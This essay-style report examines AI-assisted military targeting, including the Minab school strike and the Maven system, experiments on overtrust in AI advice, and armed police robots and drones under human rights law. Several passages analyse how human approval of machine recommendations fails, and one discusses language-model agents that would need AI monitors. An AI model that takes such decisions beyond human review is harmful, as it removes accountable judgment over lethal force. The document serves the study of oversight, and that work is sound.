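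Later reporting has supported parts of the story. In December 2024 the New York Times found that the army had allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. But no outside investigator appears to have examined Lavender or its logs, which presumably record how long each approval took.

Even if every detail is right, some of the errors came from human choices. People chose the examples the software learned from, which according to Fortune included some civil defence workers. They also chose the score above which someone became a target, and a lower threshold produces a longer list with more mistakes.

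### The school in Minab

The best-documented case is the strike on the Iranian school that Kevin Baker blamed on an outdated database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and one teacher's unborn child. Some reports give totals above 170, but the two detailed counts are close.

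The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon's inquiry was nearly complete for months, and in October officials planned to hold back its report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out since. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who described the inquiry anonymously.

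American intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the base next to it. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote them down, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, adds that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. (This is odd, because imagery from 2019 should have shown it. Either the pictures were older than that or nobody looked closely.)

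Before the war, staff entered the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help officers choose and coordinate attacks. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take hours, and Maven did much of the work in minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

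Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing published so far contradicts the second claim if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned, and Maven seems to have processed a false record correctly.

| What went wrong | Software or people? | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the site as military | People, who had not corrected it | The 2019 note, in a connected system |
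| Maven recommended the site | Software, using false data | A warning about the age of the data |
| Staff relied on Maven to find stale intelligence | People | Training in what Maven did not check |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | People | A compulsory review |
| Staff had little time to finalise targets | People, on the administration's orders | A shorter list for the first day |

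After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. So the software could apparently have done what the staff expected of it if someone had asked for these tools earlier.

PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) repeats a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has a strong incentive to emphasise American guilt. If the report is accurate, though, people overrode a machine's warning, which would be nearly the opposite of relying on AI too much.

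The Pentagon had also weakened one of the checks that did not depend on Maven. After the 2021 Kabul strike, it had built up teams to study which civilians are near a target. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the school. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have caught the problem, though a current satellite image might have been enough.

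In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike, and another on the same day, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The Pentagon declined to comment.

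#### Was there no time?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody could check a target properly at that rate, but they could have done the checks before the attack, because the school had stood in the same place for years and the United States chose the day. Rechecking 1,000 targets for two hours each would have taken 50 people one 40-hour week.

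The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. That is a serious reason to attack many targets at once, and the United States might have lost the advantage of surprise by waiting longer. But planners could have left out any building that nobody had recently looked at, and attacked it on the second or third day if it turned out to be military.

People formally approved the strike, so Maven did not make a lethal decision by itself. But it seems nobody who approved it asked what the building was by then, so the human check gave no protection against being wrong about that.

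### Following random advice

In a real strike, it is hard to know what the supervisor would have done without the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant chose from memory which it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, the participant chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The participants didn't know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

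| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These effects are large, especially since the robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. When it agreed with them, they kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. Its appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and in the second experiment participants changed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time even when the disagreement came from a plain machine that answered in a text box.

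Changing one's mind isn't always a mistake, however. Take someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

(0.28 × 0.8) / (0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.2),

or about 61 per cent, so following it would be reasonable. With random advice, the chance is only 28 per cent. The participants' error was to assume that the robot was good without any evidence, and they never learned whether an answer was correct. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

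The overall fall in accuracy is also smaller than the figures in the table, because the robot disagreed in only half the trials. Across all trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

Participants were less willing to reverse a judgment that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, and they resisted more when they felt confident. So they had not simply handed over the decision. But they had unlimited time to answer, and an officer with 20 seconds might resist less. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification and that studies with military personnel are needed.

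### Soldiers, cadets and beginners

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, came closer to that. They studied 62 US military cadets (average age 19) during three months of a course, in which 41 worked with a robot adviser in command-and-control exercises and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical war and chose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to the reverse (4 million deaths).

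The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, about 49 per cent of those with a robot adviser and 48 per cent of those with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

This suggests that people defer to advisers in general, not especially to machines. If so, replacing Maven with a trusted colonel wouldn't solve the problem. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points between robot and human advisers. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so a cadet who changed his mind may have been persuaded by a good argument. Approving a target is different, because there is a correct answer to whether the building is a school.

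Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive, and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

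The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. If the pattern also holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make them worse supervisors by moving them from distrust to overconfidence.

Long use of an AI system may also weaken the supervisor's own judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments, unrelated to war, in which people followed an AI's advice even when it was noticeably wrong. Some continued to make the AI's mistakes after the researchers had taken it away. An analyst who has worked with the same targeting software for a year may therefore not be much of an independent check on it, even when working without it.

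### How a fast system wears out its supervisor

Armies buy decision-support systems because they need targets quickly, and the supervisor's time to review each target is usually the first thing cut. For example, a staff might propose ten targets a day, one of them wrong. If reviewers spend an hour on each and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, they approve a wrong target about once every five days. The army then buys software that proposes 100 targets a day with half the error rate, so five are wrong. The same reviewers now have six minutes for each target and catch, say, 20 per cent of the mistakes, so they approve four wrong targets a day.

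The software is twice as accurate as the staff were, but the army now makes twenty times as many mistakes. The software also finds about ten times as many real targets, so commanders may well be pleased with it. The claim that there is no time for proper checks is now true, partly because the army bought the software. More reviewers would help, but an army that has just bought software for speed may not want to pay for them.

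Even a reviewer with enough time needs evidence to check. If the screen shows only a score of 87, the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing. A list of reasons helps if the reviewer can trace each one to a source, but a fluent explanation from a language model may only make a bad recommendation more convincing.

Blame matters too. Imagine an officer who thinks that a target has a probability *p* of being wrong. If *h* is what it would cost the officer's career to refuse a genuine target, and *w* what it would cost to approve a wrong one, a purely selfish officer refuses only when

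*p* > *h* / (*h* + *w*).

If wrongly approving a target and wrongly refusing one are equally bad, the officer refuses when the target is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly refusing is four times as bad, the officer refuses only when the probability that the target is wrong exceeds 0.8. A launcher that an officer spared may kill people that same night, and everyone will know who spared it. An officer who approves a wrong target can blame the software, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody after the mistaken Kabul strike. Most officers are less cynical than this, but under pressure even a conscientious one may approve a target despite doubts.

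### When software also chooses the evidence

Even a careful supervisor depends on what the screen shows. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that a new kind of system, agents built on language models, could make the supervisor's check meaningless however much time people have. These agents receive a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, use tools such as databases and sensors, look at the results and try again.

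In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks might be carrying a hostage. An agent could compare all the camera footage, notice a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and send a drone for a closer look. Older systems couldn't do this, because somebody had to program the goal in advance. But the agent also decides which sensors to trust, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a person. It remembers past missions, so it may treat two trucks differently even if they look the same to the commander.

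Davidovic proposes that, at minimum, human judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. She compares an officer who approves an AI agent's target to a prosecutor whom the police have not told about the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police's omission explains the wrongful charge. She also thinks people can't supervise such an agent directly in real time because there is too much to follow, so another AI would have to monitor it, and the humans would be judging the monitoring AI instead of the target.

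There is no public evidence that an army uses such an agent for this work throughout a targeting process, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and it has offered a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for uncrewed vehicles.

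Her analogy fits Minab well, with the analyst's 2019 note as the missing alibi. But no agent hid the note. It was in the wrong database, and commanders have always had to rely on what their staff chose to show them. Davidovic could answer that a staff officer can explain the choice afterwards, and that the number of staff officers is limited. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. An approver who regularly finds such evidence, because she has her own access to the sources, is still a large part of the explanation of who is attacked. An army can measure whether it has such approvers.

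### What could make approval real?

The simplest measure of whether officers decide in practice is how often they refuse the system's recommendations. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers refuse 2 per cent of its recommendations, they approve at least 8 per cent that are wrong, even if every refusal was correct. A low refusal rate is not a concern when the system is nearly always right, so the army also needs to know the error rate.

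It could learn more by adding false targets, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If officers receive 100 targets that a separate team knows to be wrong, and approve 60, *b* is 0.6. The team would have to stop those 60 before anybody attacked them, and the false targets would have to resemble real mistakes, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic. Such tests would probably also improve attention, because officers who know that some targets are false have a reason to look for them.

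A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of mistakes will together miss 16 per cent if their misses are independent. If both consult the same outdated database, they will still miss the 40 per cent that the database gets wrong. The second-source clause in the House bill would therefore work much better if it required recent imagery, or at least information from a separate system.

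Another remedy is to make officers think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's advice only on request, because such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still gave it up. Recording the first answer would at least let later reviewers see how often an officer had changed it.

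Written reasons also help an inspector judge how much checking officers did. Officers in a hurry will copy and paste them, but if 37,000 files contain only the words "confirmed male", the inspector can still tell that little checking took place.

Operators should be trained to spot the machine's mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and not on spotting false alarms.

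None of this works unless officers have enough time to consider each target, so an army would also have to limit how many targets each officer approves in a shift. Commanders will object that the enemy observes no such limit. This is a strong objection for a missile or a launcher that is about to drive off, and the army could have a separate, faster procedure for those. But most of the targets in the cases above were buildings and people on a list, for which the objection is weak. If an army exceeds the limit in an emergency, it should have to record that and explain it afterwards, so that exceptions don't become routine.

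Davidovic rejects a ban on such agents as unrealistic, and wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can't work. She would put more effort into testing and into fixed restrictions that no language model interprets. Palantir's new checking tools are a modest example of software that supervises software. The tools might well have caught the error in Minab, but staff could come to rely on them as they did on Maven.

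Her advice is risky because an army told that human approval is useless may abolish it and keep attacking at the same speed. It would be safer to make the rules depend on test results. If officers approve wrong targets almost as often as right ones, the Pentagon could treat the system as an autonomous weapon and require the senior review that it now avoids. The manufacturer would then have a reason to want officers who reject wrong targets.

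## May police let a machine use lethal force?

Police may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must justify each killing by what the person killed was doing or about to do, so police use of a machine could be unlawful even if the machine was good enough for a battlefield.

There seems to be no public record of a police force letting software select a person for lethal force. In the known cases, people chose the target and the machine only carried the weapon. Spagnolo (2018), in *The Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems in Domestic Law Enforcement Operations*, thought this apparent lack of practice might explain why lawyers had hardly studied how such weapons fit with human rights law. But police now own many more machines that could carry a weapon. About 1,500 American police agencies use drones, according to a Los Angeles Police Department figure that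 Bindman repeats in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*.

Christof Heyns, who wanted a human to "decide afresh" before each killing, thought autonomous weapons were even more concerning in policing than in war. *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (Heyns, 2016) argued that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. Police, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, and human rights standards demand more personal judgment about each use of force than the law of war does. In an earlier UN report, which JURIST quoted, Heyns contrasted how a state relates to people under its protection with how it relates to those it regards as enemies.

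General Comment 36 on the right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018, leaves the question slightly more open. Its condition for autonomous weapons applies "either in times of war or in times of peace", so a state that wanted to give its police such a weapon would first have the heavy burden of establishing that using it respected the right to life.

### From suspicion to a shot

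Suppose a police camera shows a man in a car park at night with a pistol in his hand. Software can recognise a pistol fairly well. But police may kill intentionally only to stop an imminent threat to life, and in much of the United States the man may carry the gun openly. He could be an off-duty officer, a shopkeeper who has just taken the pistol from a robber, or a man about to shoot his wife. To tell these cases apart, the machine would have to work out what he is saying, whom he is facing and what happened a minute earlier.

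A cautious designer could let the machine fire only at someone who is already shooting at people. This would remove much of the guesswork and is probably the best design advocates could offer. But it would not protect the first victims, and the software would still have to distinguish the attacker from an officer or bystander shooting back.

Next, the police must consider arrest and other gentler options. Under the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which contain the "strictly unavoidable" rule, officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible. If the man runs, police may not kill him just to prevent his escape. The machine would need information on whether officers could surround the car park, whether anyone else was in danger and whether a negotiator was making progress.

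A robot equipped only with a gun may have no gentler option, but the police force that sent it probably had one. Under General Comment 36, police should plan operations to minimise the risk to life and give crowd-control units less-lethal equipment. The Digital Rights Alliance's *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (2023) doubts that autonomous weapons could satisfy a rule of necessity under which no other means could remove the threat. This doubt is reasonable, since the software would have to compare using its own weapon with what other people could do.

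The Basic Principles also require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond. Officers may skip the warning if it would put them or others at undue risk, or would be pointless. A robot can give the warning through a loudspeaker, and the exception for risk to officers rarely applies because no officer is standing there. Interpreting the response is harder, because the man may be deaf, drunk or unable to understand English, and may briefly point the pistol at someone as he bends to put it down.

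In one respect, a police machine would have an easier task than a military one, which has to notice when a lawful target surrenders. The man in the car park has done nothing yet to lose his protection. If the software is unsure about him, it can hold fire, and usually nobody has died because of its uncertainty. (Holding fire is much less safe when a hostage has a gun to her head.)

The judgment must also be about the particular person targeted. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes a duty under human rights law to "individuate" the use of force, which a weapon can't fulfil by matching people to a category. The duty doesn't rule out all software, because a more sophisticated system could combine many observations of one person. It would rule out raising someone's threat score because of his neighbourhood or skin colour. General Comment 36 treats any killing based on discrimination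 as arbitrary, even if the discrimination is not written into a rule.

Human Rights Watch goes further and says force used by these weapons would be arbitrary and unlawful. That is partly a prediction about what software will be able to do, and such predictions have often been wrong. The case for putting the burden of proof on the state is stronger. No government has published tests showing that a machine can make these judgments about real people on a street.

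### The people who planned it

In the Gibraltar case, the European Court of Human Rights blamed the planners, not the soldiers. It said giving the soldiers guesses as if they were facts had made lethal force "almost unavoidable". According to *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995), the authorities were at fault for not allowing enough for mistakes in the intelligence while using soldiers trained to shoot to kill.

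The nine dissenting judges in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* warned the majority against judging the operation with hindsight. The warning is fair, because the authorities feared that the suspects would kill many people at a parade, and would have looked negligent if they had let the suspects go and a bomb had gone off.

The majority's reasoning applies closely to an autonomous weapon. A human officer at the scene can at least notice that the briefing was wrong, but the weapon has only its briefing, which consists of its training data, its thresholds and whatever a dispatcher enters. If an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a suspect is carrying a detonator and the system records "detonator: yes", the machine will act on a guess as if it were a certainty, just as the soldiers did.

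Human police also make this mistake. In November 2014, a man in Cleveland, Ohio, called the police about someone pointing a pistol in a park. He said the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. The dispatcher did not pass this on. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving. A grand jury declined to charge the officer.

Supporters of police robots can cite this case. A robot could have stopped ten metres away and talked to the boy, and if the gun had been real, he could have damaged only the robot. But the robot would have helped by giving people time to make the decision themselves.

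### Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army veteran, shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas and took refuge in a college building. Negotiators talked to him for about two hours. Police then attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and blew him up. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that he was the first person American police killed with a robot. The Policing Project, which proposes rules for police technology, says American police have not used a robot for this purpose since.

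People made every decision. David Brown, the police chief, approved the plan, and officers controlled both the robot and the bomb. Brown said that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. In 2018 a grand jury decided not to charge anyone.

The police had a strong case. Johnson had killed five people that evening and had fired at officers during the standoff. He also claimed to have planted bombs, and officers could not safely assume that he was lying or unable to set them off. The soldiers in Gibraltar had similarly feared a remote detonator. But "any other option" seems to have meant any other way of reaching Johnson. He could not easily leave, so the police could also have kept waiting.

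Lazar's comparison of options shows why this matters. The following figures are invented, and the middle column assumes that the gunman is alone.

| Option | Gunman's risk of death | Expected deaths of others, no hostages | Expected deaths of others, ten hostages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and negotiate | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Send in officers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Send a robot with a bomb | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

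If there are no hostages, using the bomb instead of sending in officers raises the gunman's risk by 0.15 and saves 0.49 of a life, so it is justified even if an officer's life counts for only a third as much as the gunman's. Compared with waiting, though, using the bomb raises his risk by 0.55 and saves only 0.04 of a life, so it is justified only if an officer's life counts for at least about 14 times as much as his. With ten hostages, using the bomb is justified in both comparisons as long as a hostage's life counts for at least as much as the gunman's.

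So a killing may be necessary if the alternative is storming the building, but not if the alternative is a siege. The police may reasonably dispute the figure for waiting, particularly if they believe the other bombs exist. Their argument would then rest on danger to the public, which is a better argument than danger to officers, because nobody has to send the officers in.

### A robot has no life to defend

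Police officers who shoot people usually say they feared for their own lives, but someone operating a robot from a van two streets away can't say this. A suspect who fires at the robot is destroying police property, and shooting him is lawful only if he also endangers a person.

American courts give police officers considerable leeway because officers often make split-second decisions in danger. In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider what led up to the threat as well as the moment of the threat itself. Much of the reason for the leeway disappears when an officer is safe and has time to think. Heyns likewise argued that machine autonomy can enhance human autonomy where people keep meaningful control. Police then have more control over the force they use, he argued, so they should meet a higher standard of responsibility.

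Robots may still be needed to protect hostages and bystanders. In May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nearly 400 officers came, but they took 77 minutes to confront and kill him, partly because they feared his rifle. If the police had had a robot with a camera and a gun, they might have sent it into the classroom much sooner, without risking an officer. A state also has a legal duty to protect people from foreseeable threats to life, so refusing to use such a robot could be a serious failure.

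This is the best case for armed police robots. It is hard to answer with a general worry about dehumanisation, because a parent at Uvalde would not have cared whether the officer who saved her child was in the room or operating a robot from outside it.

The police at Uvalde had 77 minutes, enough time for an operator to choose the target, so the case supports a remotely controlled robot and not software that picks whom to shoot. Police could not have used a bomb like the one in Dallas among children, and a gun on a robot might not have been accurate enough. Police would have to buy the robot, train its operators and test it near people before they could call it the only way to save anyone.

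The Policing Project reports that some people would bar robots from using lethal weapons but allow irritants or other less-lethal devices, because an officer at a safe distance might then not need a firearm. Unarmed machines can also help. In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a magnet on a remotely piloted drone to pull a knife from the hand of a man hiding in a garage. The man appeared to be unconscious, which made the job easier. Each new method like these makes it harder to argue that a shot was strictly unavoidable.

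Opponents of armed robots fear that police will use more force if the suspect is only a figure on a screen. They also point out that weapons can misfire and somebody may hack the controls. Nobody has good evidence on how large these effects would be. The Policing Project therefore proposes a moratorium on all use of force by police robots, including less-lethal force, while a task force studies them. It also thinks American police currently have too little oversight and too much protection from lawsuits to be trusted with such machines.

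The military arguments for letting weapons select their own targets are weaker in policing. One is that a weapon may lose contact with its operator. Thick walls can block a police robot's radio, but police can use a cable, and few criminals have jammers like the Russian army's. Speed is a better argument, since a gunman in a school can kill several people in the first minute. Campus Guardian Angel, an American company, planned to begin trials in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026 with drones that can distract an attacker, crash into him and shoot irritants. Remote pilots fly the drones, and if they can start within seconds, autonomy saves very little time.

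In a blog post about these drones, the EFF, a digital rights group, objects that demonstrations have involved mannequins in controlled conditions. A gunman who shoots at a small drone may hit children running away behind it. The company should test for this risk in a realistic exercise before a school relies on the drones.

A police department might still want software to choose targets because it can't afford enough operators. *OPD wants to expand drone use* (Khalid, 2026) reports that police in Oakland, California, presented drones as a response to staff shortages and tight budgets. That may be a sensible reason to use a camera drone, but a shortage of staff doesn't make a killing strictly unavoidable, particularly if the city could have hired another pilot.

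### Who may authorise it?

A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from a local elected body before they acquire or use military equipment, including drones and robots, and to report on it every year. San Francisco's police therefore asked the city's supervisors to approve a policy on their robots. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. Only a few senior officers could have given the order, and only after trying alternatives or concluding that these would fail.

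The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns, but wanted to be able to attach explosives to them in extreme cases. A person would have chosen the target and operated the robot. After a public outcry, the supervisors reversed themselves on 6 December and banned deadly force by robot.

San Francisco was considering permission in advance for something Dallas had improvised. One argument for doing so is that officers who have planned and trained are less likely to kill a bystander the first time they use a bomb. But once a department has a procedure for killing by robot, officers may use it earlier. Before the vote, the EFF warned of "mission creep", in which police start using equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ones. If an exceptional act is instead judged afterwards under the ordinary law on lethal force, as happened in Dallas, officers at least can't be sure that anyone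 will approve.

Elsewhere in the United States, most places have no specific rule on armed police drones or robots, and existing rules tend to cover either drones or ground robots, but not both. Virginia bars state and local agencies from using weaponised drones, with a narrow exception for certain military and space facilities. Since 2015, North Dakota has forbidden police to put lethal weapons on drones, though its law doesn't forbid less-lethal weapons. The claim in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots is therefore too sweeping.

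Two New York City council members proposed a ban on armed police robots in March 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model. The ban apparently never passed, since a council member later planned a new bill with much the same purpose. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that police policy already forbids arming the robots, but a law would make the ban permanent. The new bill would not apply to drones.

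Other bills differ on whether to bind police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York State proposal aimed at civilians and a Montana one that would also bind local police. A Massachusetts bill still pending in July 2026 would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots and let people who were harmed sue. Police could still use robotic devices for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Depending on the final wording, the emergency exception could allow police to kill someone with a robot, as they did in Dallas.

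Where there is no law, manufacturers partly decide whether police can use armed robots. According to the ACLU of Florida, one maker of robot dogs forbids customers to arm them and says it will revoke the licence of any who do, while a competitor has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, has changed its position on such bans. The EFF quotes its chief executive, Adam Bry, as saying in a podcast interview that it is "ultimately misguided" for a company to write them from a comfortable office. He was talking about the armed forces, but the EFF infers that Skydio won't restrict other customers either. Even if that inference is wrong, a police force's power to kill shouldn't depend on a company's policy.

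A good law would cover both drones and ground robots, and would forbid software to select a person for force likely to kill. If legislators wanted to allow for hostage cases, they could let a named senior officer authorise a remotely controlled weapon for the duration of one incident, if the life of someone other than the suspect was in immediate danger. The operator should be able to refuse.

### What investigators would need

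Under General Comment 36, a state must investigate potentially unlawful killings independently, promptly and thoroughly. A disciplinary inquiry inside the police is normally not enough, and there should be a criminal investigation. Relatives of the person killed should receive information about the case and be able to present evidence. If police use potentially lethal force outside the immediate context of an armed conflict, the state has a particular duty to investigate allegations about it.

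An ordinary body camera would be of limited use because it films the suspect from an officer's chest, while a robot's operator may be sitting in a van. Investigators would need the video exactly as the operator saw it, the operator's words, the time of the order and the name of whoever gave it. If the software had marked the suspect as a threat, they would also need the software's version, its confidence level and any earlier warnings it gave. Somebody outside the police and the manufacturer should hold a copy of these records.

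Police departments already have to keep some records, but few are designed for this purpose. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes a draft San Francisco policy under which police would keep drone footage for 30 days unless it was part of an open investigation. Privacy is a good reason to delete video of people walking past. But a family may take more than a month to find a lawyer, so police should keep all recordings of any use of force until the deadline for complaints has passed.

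Annual reports also have limits. Khalid writes that Oakland's police used drones 170 times in 2025, up from 145 the year before, and reported no complaints about their military equipment. But people can hardly complain about a drone if they don't know one was involved. An auditor would learn much more by watching the recordings of 20 flights picked at random.

In 2014 Heyns asked who is responsible if things go wrong when officers are less personally involved in using force (Common Dreams, 2014). A London case suggests a partial answer. In July 2005 police officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on an underground train because they believed he was a suicide bomber. No officer was prosecuted, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force as an organisation of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights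 held that the decision not to prosecute individuals had not violated the right to life.

The same could be done after a killing by a machine, even if nobody who worked on it was individually guilty. Such a conviction establishes publicly that the planning was at fault, and might force a department to withdraw the weapon. But it would probably disappoint the family, because a fine comes out of public money and they wouldn't learn from the case who judged that their son should die.

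### Borders and crowds

A gun that fires at anybody who enters a marked strip of land along a border has a very simple target profile, which takes a person's location as proof of a threat. Geneva Academy discusses such zones in its chapter on what human rights law requires. Between North and South Korea, whose war ended in an armistice and not a peace treaty, an army can seriously argue that people crossing the strip may be enemy soldiers. On an ordinary border, most people crossing it are migrants, smugglers or people who have lost their way.

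Police may not shoot any of those people for crossing. A smuggler may be carrying a gun, but police still have to show that he is about to use it. A machine could detect him, shine a light on him and call a patrol without making a lethal decision. The American border agency has tested unarmed robot dogs, according to the ACLU of Florida. Heat, distance and the length of the border may justify that kind of help, but they don't justify a gun that nobody controls, because guards usually have plenty of time to respond to a person on foot in open country.

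In a crowd of 20,000, software that mistook one unarmed person in 1,000 for a gunman would mark about 20 innocent people. The crowd might contain one real gunman, or none. A bullet that missed a real gunman could hit somebody else, and the panic could kill more people than he did.

So far, police have mostly used machines with less-lethal weapons against crowds. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. In 2022 the Israeli army installed turrets in the occupied West Bank that fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The turrets' software helped to track targets, but soldiers operated them, and in both cases people decided to use force.

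"Less-lethal" weapons can still kill, since tear gas can start a stampede and a sponge-tipped bullet can fracture a skull. General Comment 36 requires independent testing of such weapons and allows them only when gentler measures have failed or clearly won't work. It also says states should not use them on crowds they can control by less harmful means. A machine that automatically gassed everyone within 50 metres of a thrown bottle would break this rule even if the gas killed nobody. Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons would be incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly. People may well avoid protests if software could decide to shoot them.

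### When a government calls it war

A government that finds these rules too strict can claim that it is fighting an armed conflict, not policing. In an armed conflict, it may attack enemy fighters even if they pose no imminent threat, and it usually doesn't have to try to arrest them first.

Since March 2025 a task force answering to Haiti's prime minister has attacked gangs in Port-au-Prince with small explosive drones. Contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by the American Erik Prince, have reportedly helped. By autumn the United Nations had counted more than 500 deaths. In September, drones struck a district where a gang leader was preparing to hand out presents at a birthday party, and killed at least eight children. People, not software, are believed to have chosen the targets and flown the drones.

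Gangs controlled most of Haiti's capital, had killed thousands of people and were often better armed than the police. An officer who tried to arrest a gang leader on the gang's territory might have been killed. If the government could show that a particular man was about to lead a massacre and that nobody could reach him, a drone strike might have met even the police standard. But a strike on a man giving presents to children doesn't look like such a case, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has said the drone strikes were probably unlawful.

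The law of war applies if the fighting is intense enough and the groups are sufficiently organised, whatever a government calls it. Lawyers disagree about whether the violence in Haiti qualifies. If it does, the government may attack gang members who have a fighting role, but it must still follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, which protect civilians. If it doesn't, each strike has to satisfy the police standard. In either case, Haiti remains responsible for how contractors use the force it permits.

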